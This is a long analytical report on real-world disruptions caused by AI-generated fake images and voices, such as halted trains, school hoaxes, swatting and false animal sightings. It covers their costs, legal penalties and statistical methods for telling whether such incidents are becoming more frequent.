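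The same reasoning gives a different answer for a railway. A bridge stays in place, so someone who has seen a hole in it can usually photograph it. A fake picture is therefore better evidence that nothing is wrong, so an operator can learn a lot by asking the sender whether they saw the danger themselves.

### Advice for large events

In June 2026, the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, published *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a guide for organisers of large events such as that summer's football World Cup. It recommends that they rehearse for a faked official ordering an evacuation, a cloned voice phoning the operations centre, a swatting call and a false livestream, and that staff practise pausing to verify before they respond.

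Several of the measures make it harder for an impostor to trigger a response. Organisers should give authorised staff a passphrase that changes regularly, require two people to approve any sensitive action, and confirm unexpected orders through a separate channel. These are sensible precautions for a stadium, where a false evacuation could cause a crush. They would not have helped in the documented cases where a frightened relative or resident raised the alarm, because that person would not have had a passphrase.

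Other measures speed up corrections. Organisers should prepare messages in advance, agree with social media companies on how to get dangerous fakes taken down, and publish official images with content credentials. The Center also warns against relying on detection software alone and concludes that procedures will give events more lasting protection than technology.

That conclusion fits the cases in which inspections and confessions, not software, exposed the fakes. However, the Center bases its advice mainly on government guidance and operational practice, not on trials, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Pausing to check residents' photos more carefully might have prevented the false alerts in Daejeon and Onagawa, but it would have delayed the warnings if the animals had been there.

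### Charges and maximum penalties

Prosecutors can reduce the number of attempts only if would-be hoaxers expect to be caught and care about the punishment. Maximum penalties are high in some places. KABC's *Man Who Faked Venomous Snake Story Could Face Arrest* (2026) reports the maximum for California. The others are set by Article 137 of South Korea's Criminal Act, section 14:40.1 of Louisiana's Revised Statutes and Article 291-1 of China's Criminal Law.

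| Place | Example | Offence | Maximum for an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Wolf in Daejeon | Obstructing official duties by deception | Five years in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
| California | Snake in Santa Ana | Making a false report | One year in jail |
| Louisiana | Gun picture in Youngsville | Terrorizing | 15 years in prison and a $15,000 fine |
| China | Glass bridge in Zhangjiajie | Probably spreading false reports of danger | Three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious |

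Actual outcomes are usually much milder. In Santa Ana, police were still preparing a case for the district attorney in early October and said the man could face arrest and a citation. The Star reports that the Lucknow student received a warning. Of the six Chinese cases Global Times describes, four ended in administrative penalties, which police impose without a trial. In the other two, police took "criminal compulsory measures", which are restraints such as detention or bail during an investigation, not a sentence.

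Many of the makers are also children, so the adult maximum penalty is a poor guide to what they face. The 12-year-old who made a picture of a gun at a school in Bellingham, Washington, went to juvenile court and could face a felony harassment charge, according to MyBellinghamNow. In 2024, before AI images were common in school threats, a sheriff in Polk County, Florida, tried a more direct approach. He announced that he would seek restitution from the students he charged, to cover the cost of investigating and responding to the threats (Education Week, 2024).

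### Does prosecution reduce hoaxes?

Nobody seems to have measured whether prosecutions and stiffer penalties reduce hoaxes, whether or not the hoaxes use AI. The Educator's School Safety Network credits them for the fall in false reports at American schools, but it did not compare places that prosecuted with places that did not. Reports tend to fall after a wave whatever the police do, and police make most of their arrests during or just after waves, so a fall after an arrest is weak evidence that the arrest caused it.

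Research on other crimes suggests that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. That chance seems low for anonymous threats. The Indian figures for 2024 in the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Bomb Threat Calls to Various Airlines Across the Country* (2025) work out to one arrest for every 56 hoax threats to airlines, although one person may have sent dozens. A synthetic picture sent to a relative is much easier to trace, as the arrests in Daejeon and Qinghai showed, so deterrence is more likely to work against pranks than against anonymous emails.

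But pranksters may not realise they are breaking the law. A clear warning that such pictures lead to emergency calls might deter them more than a longer sentence would. News of an arrest can spread that warning, though it also tells more people about the prank.

Harsh penalties could lengthen disruptions. Confessions ended the search in Santa Ana and the hunt for a crocodile in Vietnam, and a hoaxer who fears years in prison has a strong reason to stay silent. Police could reduce this risk by promising leniency to anyone who confesses within the first hour. They could then record whether hoaxers come forward sooner.

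### When a real warning looks fake

If staff respond to the many fakes by trusting pictures less, they will sometimes ignore a real danger, and the public may do the same. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that people who know fakes exist become more likely to dismiss real evidence or to hesitate when a genuine warning arrives. Legal scholars call the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend". The Center for Internet Security also lists the risk that people will dismiss real evidence, including evidence of incidents during an event.

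There seems to be no well-documented case of an operator ignoring a real danger because staff thought the report was AI-made. The helpline in Telangana comes closest, since its callers sent fake photos of real snakes and a stricter rule would have left them without help. In another near example, at Bellaire High School, the police posted that the picture of the fire was AI-generated while a real refrigerant leak was keeping students outside. A parent who saw only that post could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

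False alarms can damage trust even when no AI is involved. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, an evacuation alert went by mistake to the phones of 10 million people across the county. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro argue in *False alerts … can undermine trust and provoke anxiety* that such errors can make people less willing to believe later warnings. The public alerts about the wolf in Daejeon, the bear in Onagawa and the snake in Santa Ana may have had a similar effect locally, though no one appears to have surveyed the residents.

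The lack of known cases in which staff dismissed a picture of a real danger is only slightly reassuring. If one picture in 1,000 is real, staff would have to dismiss about 1,000 pictures, on average, before missing one real danger, and fewer than 30 disruptions have been documented. Such a mistake would also be hard to find, because an investigator might record a slow response without learning why staff had doubted the report. Control rooms could look for these mistakes by checking whether staff had set aside earlier reports of confirmed emergencies, and recording why.

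Teaching the public about fakes could make this error more common. The Center recommends explaining likely hoaxes to people before an event so that they are harder to fool. But a message that says only "beware of AI pictures" could make people doubt a genuine photo of smoke in a stand. A safer message would tell them where to confirm a warning and to move away from possible danger while they check.

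## What do the disruptions cost?

Nobody has published the cost of the Carlisle Bridge halt, and hardly any of the other documented cases has a published cost. Forecasters have to use figures from older hoaxes, but those figures measure different things. Some cover the staff and equipment sent out, some the lost service, and a few the fall in share prices. There is no published figure for the harm to people whose real emergencies had to wait.

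### Staff and equipment

Swatting is the closest comparison, because a dispatcher who believes a call sends the same officers whether a person or a program is speaking. Campus Safety's *School Swatting Threats* (2024) collects estimates of what one response costs, which differ by a factor of ten.

| Cost of one response | Who produced the estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $10,000 | Anti-Defamation League, a civil-rights group | Any swatting, without investigations, repairs or counselling |
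| $15,000 to $25,000 | Lauren Shapiro, City University of New York | Any swatting |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | Don Beeler, head of the school-safety company TDR | Police time at a school |
| At least $100,000 | David Riedman, K-12 School Shooting Database | A school response, including SWAT teams, off-duty officers and outside agencies |

Beeler's figure of $50,000 to $100,000 assumes that a police officer costs $125 to $150 an hour, a rule of thumb he gave KOMO News after swatting calls to schools in Washington state in 2023. At those rates, the figure covers about 330 to 800 officer-hours, or 100 officers working for three to eight hours. Some school hoaxes have drawn that many officers, but most AI pranks have not.

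Riedman reached his figure during an 11-month project with The Economist, though in *What is swatting and is it getting worse?* he calls his minimum a rough estimate. He also put the cost of false threats to American schools in 2023 at more than $82.3 million. His database has 723 hoaxes for that year, which would come to $72.3 million at $100,000 each, so either the average was closer to $114,000 or the total includes hoaxes missing from the database.

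*The cost of false reports of school shootings* (Hughes, 2022) includes a far lower estimate from George Roberts, a former high-school principal in Maryland. He added up the hourly pay of the principals, police officers and others involved and got hundreds to thousands of dollars a day. His estimate covers the staff time a school spends on a false report, not a mass deployment.

Most AI pranks probably cost about as much as Roberts's false reports. On 8 October 2025, a woman in North Bethesda, Maryland, sent her husband an AI picture of an intruder on their couch, and he called the police. About eight police cars set off, according to a court document cited by The Banner, though the police said half a dozen. At $150 an hour per officer, eight cars would cost $600 with one officer each for half an hour, or $2,400 with two officers each for a full hour.

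The woman agreed to donate $1,000 to the police in return for having the charges dismissed, according to FOX 5 DC's *Maryland woman to donate $1,000 to police after faking home invasion* (2026). The donation may roughly cover the cost of the police response, which is unusual. The case passes the tests for a disruption and is not among the 27 counted so far, so the total is at least 28.

### Who pays for a halted railway?

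British rail companies compensate one another for delays under a scheme called Schedule 8. Staff must first establish what caused each delay and who was responsible, following *Delay Attribution Principles and Rules* (2023) from the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). The payments are based on these records, and ORR notes that companies also use them to make the business case for improvements.

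Every four weeks, a formula compares the delays and cancellations caused by Network Rail and the train operators with the regulator's targets for each. If Network Rail has done worse than its target, it pays the operators, and the reverse also applies. Network Rail's *Payments for disruption on the railway* explains that the money replaces fares the operators will lose later, because passengers who suffer delays tend to travel less. The money does not cover refunds to passengers, which operators pay themselves.

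The Carlisle Bridge picture came from outside the rail industry. Delays from outside causes, such as trespassers, generally count against Network Rail, so it probably bore the cost of the delay as well as the inspection. Train operators would have paid any refunds, and passengers and freight customers lost time. Two weeks after the halt, CMS listed who bears such costs among the legal issues raised by the case, but did not give an answer.

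Network Rail could in principle try to recover its costs from whoever made the picture. It works out the cost of a single incident only if the disruption was significant, or if an identified third party caused it and the money could realistically be recovered, as when a vehicle hits a bridge. At Lancaster, nobody identified the maker. Even if someone had, Network Rail would have had to persuade a court that a person who posted a picture, perhaps without thinking about the railway, was responsible for its decision to stop trains. That person might also have been unable to pay.

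A published figure for Lancaster is therefore unlikely. The best substitute is the average cost of delays from a trespass incident, about £6,100 in 2025/26 according to British government figures. The halt affected 32 trains, probably more than a typical trespasser delays, but it happened when few passengers were travelling. It probably cost between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of pounds.

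### School hours

TDR has also estimated the value of lost teaching. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas school bomb threats* reports the company's figure of $10.3 million for 184 threats that affected 652,000 students in one school year, or about $56,000 a threat and $16 a student. Beeler compares it to paying a tutor for an hour that the tutor has to spend standing outside.

The figure of $16 per student is plausible. A district that spends $14,000 a year on each student for about 1,170 school hours pays about $12 per student per hour, so $16 covers a little over an hour and 20 minutes. At that rate, a school of 800 students that closed for a six-and-a-half-hour day would lose about $62,000 of teaching. That loss is not extra spending, however, and the district recovers much of it if it makes up the day later.

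TDR's Florida figures are hard to reconcile with those for Texas. WPTV reports more than 1,500 threats, $65 million in losses and $8 million in lost teaching time. That is about $5,300 in lost teaching time per threat, a tenth of the Texas figure. The Texas threats may have affected bigger schools for longer, and the totals may include different things. Both sets of figures are a weak basis for estimating what a fake picture costs a school.

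In Washington state in 2023, 17 swatting threats affected 55,000 students and cost $1.3 million in lost resources, according to Campus Safety. That averages about $76,000 per threat, which is within Beeler's range, but he was also commenting on those incidents, so the two figures may not be independent.

Some lost services have no obvious price. On 20 August 2026, Singapore's water agency received a report, with a photo, of a crocodile at Pandan Reservoir, a popular kayaking spot. The agency suspended water activities and searched for the animal. By the following evening, it had found that the photo was fake and activities had resumed, according to *Fake crocodile sighting at Pandan Reservoir investigated by police* (Singh, 2026). TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026) reports that a man allegedly made the picture with Google's Gemini and sent it to a colleague. The suspension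 was a loss to people who had planned to kayak, but nobody has put a sum on it. The case brings the number of documented disruptions to at least 29.

### Diverted and delayed flights

The best figure for airlines' losses is second-hand. According to The Week, a senior Indian officer told the news agency PTI that airlines reported losing about 30 million rupees (roughly $350,000) on each hoax they had to act on. India's threat committees judged about 80 of the 1,019 threats in 2024 specific enough to act on, which gives a total of about $28 million. Applying the same loss to all 1,019 threats would give about $360 million.

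Travel Industry News makes a similar mistake. It relays an estimate from two former airline officials that threats to more than 170 flights over nine days in October 2024 would cost about 6 billion rupees (around $70 million). They assumed 15 million rupees for a domestic flight and 50 to 55 million for an international one, then took an average of about 35 million. (The article gives some of these sums in lakh, or 100,000 rupees, but the total works only in crore, or 10 million.)

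That average assumes half the flights were international. If four in five were domestic, it would fall to about 22 million rupees. The calculation also assumes every threatened flight cost as much as a disrupted one, although IndiGo said that passengers on all 13 of its flights threatened on one of those days got off safely at their destinations.

India's government does not appear to have published any figures for losses. In February 2025, a member of parliament asked the Ministry of Civil Aviation how many threats there were in 2024 and how much money airlines lost because of them. The minister replied with the number of threats and arrests but no loss figure. In an earlier reply, reported by Onmanorama, the government acknowledged that hoaxes harm the operations of some flights but gave no figure. Mayur Patel of the travel-data company OAG called the cost to airlines "significant" in an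 interview with Mukherji, but he did not give a figure either.

### Emergencies that waited

Officials often say that hoaxes divert help from people who need it. After the North Bethesda prank, the county's chief prosecutor spoke of "already strained resources", and Oxley warns that fakes could pull responders away from real incidents. Neither gives an example of someone who had to wait for help because of a hoax, and nobody seems to have measured how many people have.

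The cost of diverting officers depends on how many urgent calls arrive while they are away, how much longer those callers wait, and how much harm the wait does. Suppose a town receives four urgent calls an hour and a fake occupies most of its patrol cars for 30 minutes, so two callers wait longer than they should. If one such delay in 10,000 leads to a death, and the town values a life at $10 million, the two delays have an expected cost of $2,000. That is about as much as the staff time in North Bethesda, but the one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and changing it would change the estimate proportionally.

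Adding the $2,000 to the cost of staff time would count some of the harm twice. The town pays officers on shift whether or not a hoaxer calls, so unless it pays overtime, the main loss from sending them is the work they would otherwise have done. An hourly rate is a crude estimate of the value of that work, and the harm to callers who waited is part of the same loss.

Police forces could replace the invented figure with a measurement. Their dispatch records would show whether urgent calls in the same district took longer to answer during a hoax than at the same hour in other weeks.

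Racing to a false emergency is also dangerous. After the "homeless man" pranks, police in Yonkers, New York, warned that officers might rush into a home to catch an intruder who did not exist, Good Morning America reported. Mo Canady, who leads an association of school police officers, told Hughes that a high-speed response raises the risk to everyone on the road.

### The Pentagon image

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a Facebook account that had also shared QAnon conspiracy material posted a picture of a large plume of smoke, claiming it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture soon spread to Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including those of RT, a Russian state-controlled news network, and ZeroHedge, a financial news site. A paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which had no connection with the news agency Bloomberg, also posted it.

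Just after 10 a.m. in New York, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell by about 0.3% to its lowest point of the session, according to The Standard. A Pentagon duty officer said there were no reported incidents, and the police in Arlington, Virginia, tweeted that there was no explosion. The index quickly rebounded. RT and ZeroHedge deleted their posts, Twitter suspended Bloomberg Feed, and Facebook blocked the original.

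Many observers suspected that AI had made the picture, but nobody established its origin. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, pointed to a fence that merged into the crowd barriers and to the lack of any other pictures or witnesses. Investors may also have been quicker to sell that day because Washington was in a standoff over the government's debt limit, as Hetzner (2023) notes in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls*.

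Ten years earlier, a false report with no image had moved the market further. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by nearly 1% within minutes and then recovered. Hilotin's *When fake news meets oil markets* puts the temporary loss at more than $100 billion, while Oxley writes of hundreds of billions. The lower figure is more plausible, because the companies in the index were worth roughly $14 trillion, and nearly 1% of that is less than $140 billion.

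The hacked post caused a percentage fall about three times as large as the Pentagon picture did. A trusted account probably mattered more than visual evidence, though two events on different days aren't enough to establish that.

### Why the market value did not vanish

In May 2023, the companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $35 trillion, so a fall of 0.3% took about $100 billion off their quoted value. Nobody lost that amount, because quoted value is the latest share price multiplied by the total number of shares, and most shareholders did not trade during those minutes. When the price recovered, their shares were worth about the same as before.

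Only people who traded gained or lost. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at $99.70, shortly before the price returned to $100, lost $300, and the buyer gained $300. If traders exchanged $5 billion of shares during the dip at prices that averaged 0.15% too low, sellers would have lost $7.5 million to buyers, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the fall in quoted value. Bets on the index through futures and options would add to the sum transferred, but each loss on those bets would also be someone else's gain.

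A transfer can still be a serious harm. Hetzner points out that someone who planned the hoax would have had time to profit, and that profit would have come from the people who sold. Other losses are not transfers, such as trading fees and the hours firms spend checking the news. A false price that lasted for days might also lead a company to cancel an investment. But if a forecaster added $100 billion to the cost of disruptions, that figure would dwarf all the others, even though almost nobody paid it.

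### Did fake footage move oil prices in 2026?

Hilotin argues that oil is especially exposed to fakes because traders react to reports of attacks on tankers and refineries before anyone can confirm them. During the 2026 conflict involving Iran, several widely shared videos of supposed missile strikes, some with millions of views, turned out to be altered or unrelated footage. Hilotin doesn't connect any of these videos to a change in the oil price. The article's clearest example of a market reaction is the Associated Press hack, which moved share prices.

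The article also relies heavily on Hydaway Digital, a company that sells a tool for detecting fakes and benefits from alarm about them. The claim that fake footage moved oil prices in 2026 is plausible, but no case has been documented so far. Convincing evidence would include the time of a particular post, minute-by-minute prices before and after it, and no genuine news in between. That would be hard to find during a war, when real strikes were also moving the price.

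### Fifty small events and one large one

An average cost per disruption can mislead badly when one rare event could cost more than all the others combined. In an invented example, a country has 50 small disruptions a year at £10,000 each, which cost £0.5 million in total. It also has a 2% chance each year of a disruption that costs £100 million, such as a deadly crush after a faked evacuation order. That adds an average of £2 million a year (0.02 × £100 million). The expected total is £2.5 million a year, and four-fifths of it comes from an event that does not happen in most years.

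No ten-year record of costs could produce the right estimate, which is £2.5 million a year. The chance of ten years without the large event is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and a forecaster with that record would estimate £0.5 million a year, a fifth of the right figure. If the event happened once in those ten years, the estimate would be £10.5 million a year, more than four times the right figure.

A small error in the assumed 2% annual chance of a large disruption matters more than a large error in the number of small ones. Doubling the small disruptions to 100 a year adds £0.5 million to the expected annual cost, while raising the chance of a large one from 2% to 3% adds £1 million. Four years without a large disruption are too few to tell whether the chance is 2% or 3%. The Jeffreys prior, which adds half an event to the count, would give a rate of 0.125 a year and an expected cost of £12.5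 million a year, but that figure comes almost entirely from the prior. Reporting the cost of an ordinary year separately from that of the assumed large disruption is more informative, because readers can then change the assumption.

Rare events do not always account for most of the average cost. In December 2017, a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, killed Andrew Finch while responding to a swatting call, and the city later paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit. If one swatting call in 5,000 led to a payment of that size, it would add $1,000 to the average cost of a call, a tenth of the Anti-Defamation League's minimum estimate for the cost of the response. This calculation counts only the city's payment, not the value of the life lost.

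The Wichita settlement is the largest documented payment after a single hoax that sent out an emergency service, and the call did not involve AI. None of the 29 synthetic cases has a reported death or a reported cost in the millions. Riedman's figure of $100,000 per case is far too high for a prank like the one in North Bethesda, but even at that rate the 29 would have cost $2.9 million. Counting each of the 11 Colorado schools separately would raise the total to $3.9 million, still less than a sixth of what fraudsters took from Arup with one faked video call.

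## Are these disruptions becoming more frequent and more costly?

Reported disruptions were far more common in 2025 and 2026 than in the two years before. Of the 29 known cases, one is from 2023, none is from 2024, 14 are from 2025, 13 are from 2026 up to early December, and one, the tiger hoax in Odisha, is undated. Chance cannot explain the jump after 2024, but thinner searches of the earlier years explain an unknown part of it. The count has not clearly risen since 2025, and there are too few cost figures to show a trend.

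### Testing a rise

Suppose a railway has three disruptions in one year and nine in the next. Small counts vary a lot by chance, so this increase could occur even if the underlying rate stayed the same. In that case, each of the 12 disruptions would be equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a fair coin. Nine or more heads come up in 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, so at least nine of the 12 disruptions would fall in the later year about 7% of the time.

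For any two periods, the chance is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where n is the total number of events, k is the number in the later period, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j events from n, and p is the chance that any one event falls in the later period. If reporting has not changed, p is the later period's share of the total time. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, describe how Microsoft uses the test to see whether a software update makes its cloud computers fail more often. If events follow the Poisson model, no other test of this kind misses fewer real rises for the same number of false alarms.

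The 7% is the chance of such a split if the rate is constant, not the chance that the rate is constant. By convention, analysts call a rise significant when the first of these chances is below 5%, so a rise from three to nine falls just short. The forecaster also has to choose the two periods before looking at the counts, because starting the later period at the beginning of a wave will produce a rise in almost any record.

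Better reporting in the later year would raise p, the probability that a recorded event falls in that year. If events in the later year were twice as likely to be recorded, p would be 2/3 even if the true rate had not changed. Nine or more of the 12 events would then fall in the later year 39% of the time, so the apparent tripling would not be unusual.

### How many events it takes

The test can also miss a real rise. With 12 events, the split must be at least as uneven as two and ten to be significant, and a true doubling of the rate would produce such a split 18% of the time.

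| Total events in two equal periods | Events needed in the later period | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 20 | 58% |
| 60 | 37 | 83% |
| 80 | 48 | 91% |

A forecaster needs about 60 events, such as 20 in one period and 40 in the next, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. There are 18 dated cases from 2025 and 2026 if each wave of copying is counted once. If the rate doubled at the start of 2027, the next two years would add about 36 cases, and the test would probably detect the change at the end of 2028.

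Those figures assume that events are independent, but hoaxes come in waves. Yearly totals of false reports at American schools vary so much that, in a model fitted to four of them, the count at least doubles from one year to the next about 30% of the time, even when the underlying average stays the same. Only a rise of about tenfold would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the four totals may include real changes in the average. Finding more events within the same two years would not help much in detecting a trend, because many of them belong to the same wave. Data from more years would help, as would counting each wave once.

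Pandey and colleagues tried their test on wave-like counts and found that it performed about as well as a test designed for such counts. However, its 5% threshold does not produce a 5% false alarm rate on this data, so the forecaster has to work out a stricter threshold from past variation.

### What the counts show

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 depends on what a forecaster counts. The last column gives the chance that at least that many of the cases would fall in 2026 if the rate were constant, allowing for the missing weeks of December.

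| Cases counted | 2025 | 2026 to early December | Chance at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 13 | 58% |
| All, with each wave counted once | 8 | 10 | 35% |
| AI origin admitted or found | 10 | 7 | 80% |
| AI origin admitted or found, with each wave counted once | 4 | 7 | 23% |

None of these is close to 5%. The last row has the largest rise, but two of its 2026 cases, Jabalpur and Youngsville, may have happened in late 2025. Moving both to the earlier period would change the split from four and seven to six and five.

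Known cases fell from 13 between September and early December 2025 to at most three in the same period of 2026. Seven of the 13 involved the "homeless man" prank. The 2026 figure will probably grow, because databases can take more than six months to add a case.

The earlier jump is much larger. With each wave counted once, the searches found one case from 2023–24 and 18 from 2025–26. If the true rate were constant, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 20,000 tries. But if the searches were about three and a half times as likely to find a case from the later period, it would occur about 5% of the time, even at a constant rate.

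Growth in all recorded AI incidents roughly indicates how much reporting could have changed. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 1.9 times the average of the previous two years. Even if better reporting caused all of that growth, it would not fully explain the jump in disruptions, though less thorough searches could explain the rest.

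A real rise after 2024 is still likely, though its size is unknown. Seven of the cases in the original table would have been hard to cause without an edited photo, and all seven date from September 2025 or later.

### More reporting of AI as a cause

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, press attention can distort a trend in either direction, and reporters may cover AI failures less as they become routine. A flat count could therefore hide a rise. For example, if the press reported a hypothetical 60% of disruptions in 2025 and 40% in 2026, the 14 known cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026 would imply about 23 and 33 actual disruptions.

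The press may report only a small share of incidents. Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) cites more than 850 verified swatting calls to American schools in 2023–24. The Educator's School Safety Network, which relies on media reports, logged 158 false reports that year. If both define false reports in roughly the same way, the press-based count included fewer than one in five, and a modest change in coverage could double the count.

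Staff also have to recognise that AI was involved. The Alliance reports that emergency call-takers noticed a robotic tone, flat cadence or unusual phrasing in voices they took to be AI-generated. These signs also occur in older text-to-speech software and are absent from a good voice clone. Reports of AI voices could therefore rise because staff have heard about the technology, or fall because the voices have improved.

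Police could test whether synthetic-voice hoaxes are becoming more common or staff are just recognising more of them. They could play the same listeners a mix of hoax calls from 2023 and 2026, in random order and without dates. If the listeners found similar shares of synthetic voices in both years while the official count had risen, better recognition would probably explain the rise. The total number of hoaxes cannot settle the question alone, because it would stay flat whether staff were relabelling old kinds of hoax or hoaxers were replacing ordinary calls with synthetic ones.

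### More fakes, with the same chance of disruption

If people make twice as many fakes and each is as likely to stop a service as before, the number of disruptions doubles. That rise is real, and it delays passengers as much as any other would, but it is not evidence that fakes have become more convincing or operators easier to fool.

The total number of incidents can rise while the rate falls, as happened with self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes involving automated vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about nine to about five.

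Even with a good denominator, a trend can remain uncertain. When Abraham and colleagues divided the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by miles driven in California, the rate appeared to decline, but a slope that steep would occur by chance 27% of the time.

The closest thing to a count of fakes reaching an organisation comes from the snake-rescue helpline in Telangana, where the number of AI-generated photos rose roughly tenfold in July 2026. The number of known disruptions worldwide barely changed between 2025 and 2026. If fakes everywhere had grown as fast as the helpline's, the chance of any one fake causing a disruption would have fallen by about 90%. However, one helpline is a poor sample of the world, and many of its callers had a real snake in the house.

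Operators could directly measure the chance that a fake causes a disruption by recording the fakes they dismiss as well as those they act on. If a control room halted trains for two of 20 fakes one year and four of 40 the next, the rise in halts would come entirely from the larger number of fakes, because the chance of a halt stayed at 10%.

### Wider definitions

Three cases from 2026 show how easily a looser definition could create an apparent rise in disruptions. In July, police in Calgary were searching for a missing 11-year-old boy. The Canadian Press' *Police warn AI images clouding search for missing 11-year-old boy in Calgary* (2026) reports that online misinformation was taking resources away from the search. Some of it was AI-altered images and videos presented as showing the boy or his location. If officers left other work to check those images, the case passes the three tests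 for a disruption. But police were describing misinformation in general, including a false report that the boy had been found dead, so the share of the work that AI images caused is unknown.

In the same month, police in Waco, Texas, warned residents about AI-generated crime alerts after a report of an officer shooting turned out to describe a training exercise (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*). The report seems to have been an automated error rather than a fake, and there is no sign that it interrupted a service. The third case, the picture of a collapsed bridge near Wyoming, Michigan, worried the police, according to Dunmire, but did not lead to any closures.

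Adding all three would raise the 2026 count from 13 to 16, and a forecaster who left the 2025 count at 14 would report a rise. But the same looser rule would also admit near misses from 2025, such as the Bellaire fire picture, the false report in St Petersburg and the Queensland bridge. The counts would then be 17 for 2025 and 16 for 2026. The forecaster has to apply the same definition to both years.

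Official logs are also a weak guide to whether swatting is becoming more frequent. The Public Safety Threat Alliance found that American agencies have no common definition of swatting and often record these calls as a "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines". When an agency introduces a code for swatting, its count will rise from zero even if it receives no more hoaxes than before.

### Hours, staff and money

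Seven cases have approximate durations. The three from 2025 (Lancaster, Newark and Lucknow) ended within hours, while the four from 2026 (Jabalpur, Daejeon, Santa Ana and the Singapore reservoir) took a night or longer to resolve. If duration were unrelated to year, the chance that the three shortest would all fall in 2025 would be 1 in 35, or about 3%.

One missing case could weaken this apparent evidence that disruptions are getting longer. In January 2026, fire crews went to the school in Soweto and presumably saw at once that nothing was burning, though nobody published how long the visit took. Adding it as a very short case raises the 3% to 12.5%. Other short cases have probably gone unreported in both years. The test is also less convincing because the pattern in the seven cases prompted it.

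Durations vary so widely that a forecaster would need about 70 timed disruptions in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the typical duration, and there are seven in total. This estimate is based on the spread of the six rough detection times used earlier, which range from 1.5 to 144 hours.

The number of staff deployed is even harder to compare because the reports use different units, such as officers in Fountain, teams in Lucknow and trucks in Manila, so we can't tell from these figures whether the average response has grown.

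There is even less evidence on cost. The clearest sum attached to a known case is the $1,000 donation in North Bethesda, which was part of a legal settlement and not a measured cost. Older estimates for swatting would not help, because multiplying every case by the same $10,000 or $100,000 makes the total proportional to the number of cases. The trend in cost per event is therefore "unclassifiable", like the trend in railway halts.

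Microsoft's experience suggests recording the number and the duration of disruptions separately. Its cloud service used to track total downtime, but according to Pandey and colleagues, a fault that caused many brief reboots annoyed customers while barely changing that total. The company's systems could also record that a machine had stopped more accurately than how long it was down. Microsoft switched to tracking the number of interruptions per year of machine use.

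### Six indicators

Six measurements, repeated in the same way each time, would show whether frequency or cost is rising.

| Indicator | Source | Unit | Update | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions on a fixed list | The same news outlets and operators each time | Cases, with waves also counted once | Quarterly | Outlets lose interest as fakes become routine |
| Synthetic share of all hoax disruptions | School hoax counts and repeated surveys of call centres | Percentage | Yearly | Staff miss good fakes and blame AI for ordinary hoaxes |
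| Emergency-service logs | Dispatch and control-room records, by information request if necessary | Fakes received per 100,000 calls, including those dismissed | Every six months | Codes differ between services and change over time |
| Median disruption time | The same logs, from first action to stand-down | Hours | Yearly | Short cases may never get an entry |
| Cost per event | Operators' staffing and delay records | Staff hours and service hours, then money | Yearly | Operators tend to cost only serious cases |
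| Sectors affected | The fixed list and the logs | Sectors with at least one case that year | Yearly | Rises when searchers find more cases |

The fixed list needs to include outlets in several languages and should stay the same even when a better source appears. A forecaster can put the new source on a second list and start a separate series. The number of sectors affected should also be compared with care, because 30 cases will usually cover more sectors than ten even if nothing else has changed. So far the number has stayed at three, with emergency services, schools and a railway in 2025 and emergency services, schools and a reservoir in 2026.

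A survey that APCO ran with the Alliance between December 2025 and January 2026 offers a possible baseline for the share of swatting that involves synthetic media. Of the 766 people working in American emergency communications who responded, 641 reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year. The Alliance also reports 262 "instances" of AI-generated voices. Its neighbouring figures are numbers of respondents, so this one probably is too, which would mean that about a third of all respondents had encountered such a voice.

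The 641 respondents reported at least 1,821 incidents, counting the lowest number in each survey band. If the 262 were individual calls, they would make up at most 14% of that total, not a third. APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the respondents as professionals, not centres, so colleagues may have reported the same calls.

The survey did not measure change over time, but repeating it would. If 766 similar respondents answered the same question again, a rise of about five percentage points from the current third would be distinguishable from chance. The next survey should have only one person per centre report how many swatting calls the centre received and how many of those used a synthetic voice.

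Logs would be the best source, but they are hard to get. In the survey, 60 respondents could not say how many incidents they had handled, partly because of old logging systems, and 277 said that no outside body tracked their data. In Britain, Network Rail and the police are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which normally requires an answer within 20 working days. They can refuse a request that would take more than about 18 hours of work, so asking for every false alarm that mentioned a picture would probably fail. A request for one type of incident at one control room over three months would have a much better chance.

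### Which indicator would move first

If the risk were rising, the first sign would probably be more fakes in emergency-service logs. Most fakes that reach a dispatcher or controller cause a brief check or nothing at all, so their number could grow many times over before one closed a school or made the news. The surge at the Telangana helpline, for example, has not added any cases to the list of known disruptions. The logs would give this early warning only if they included fakes that staff dismissed.

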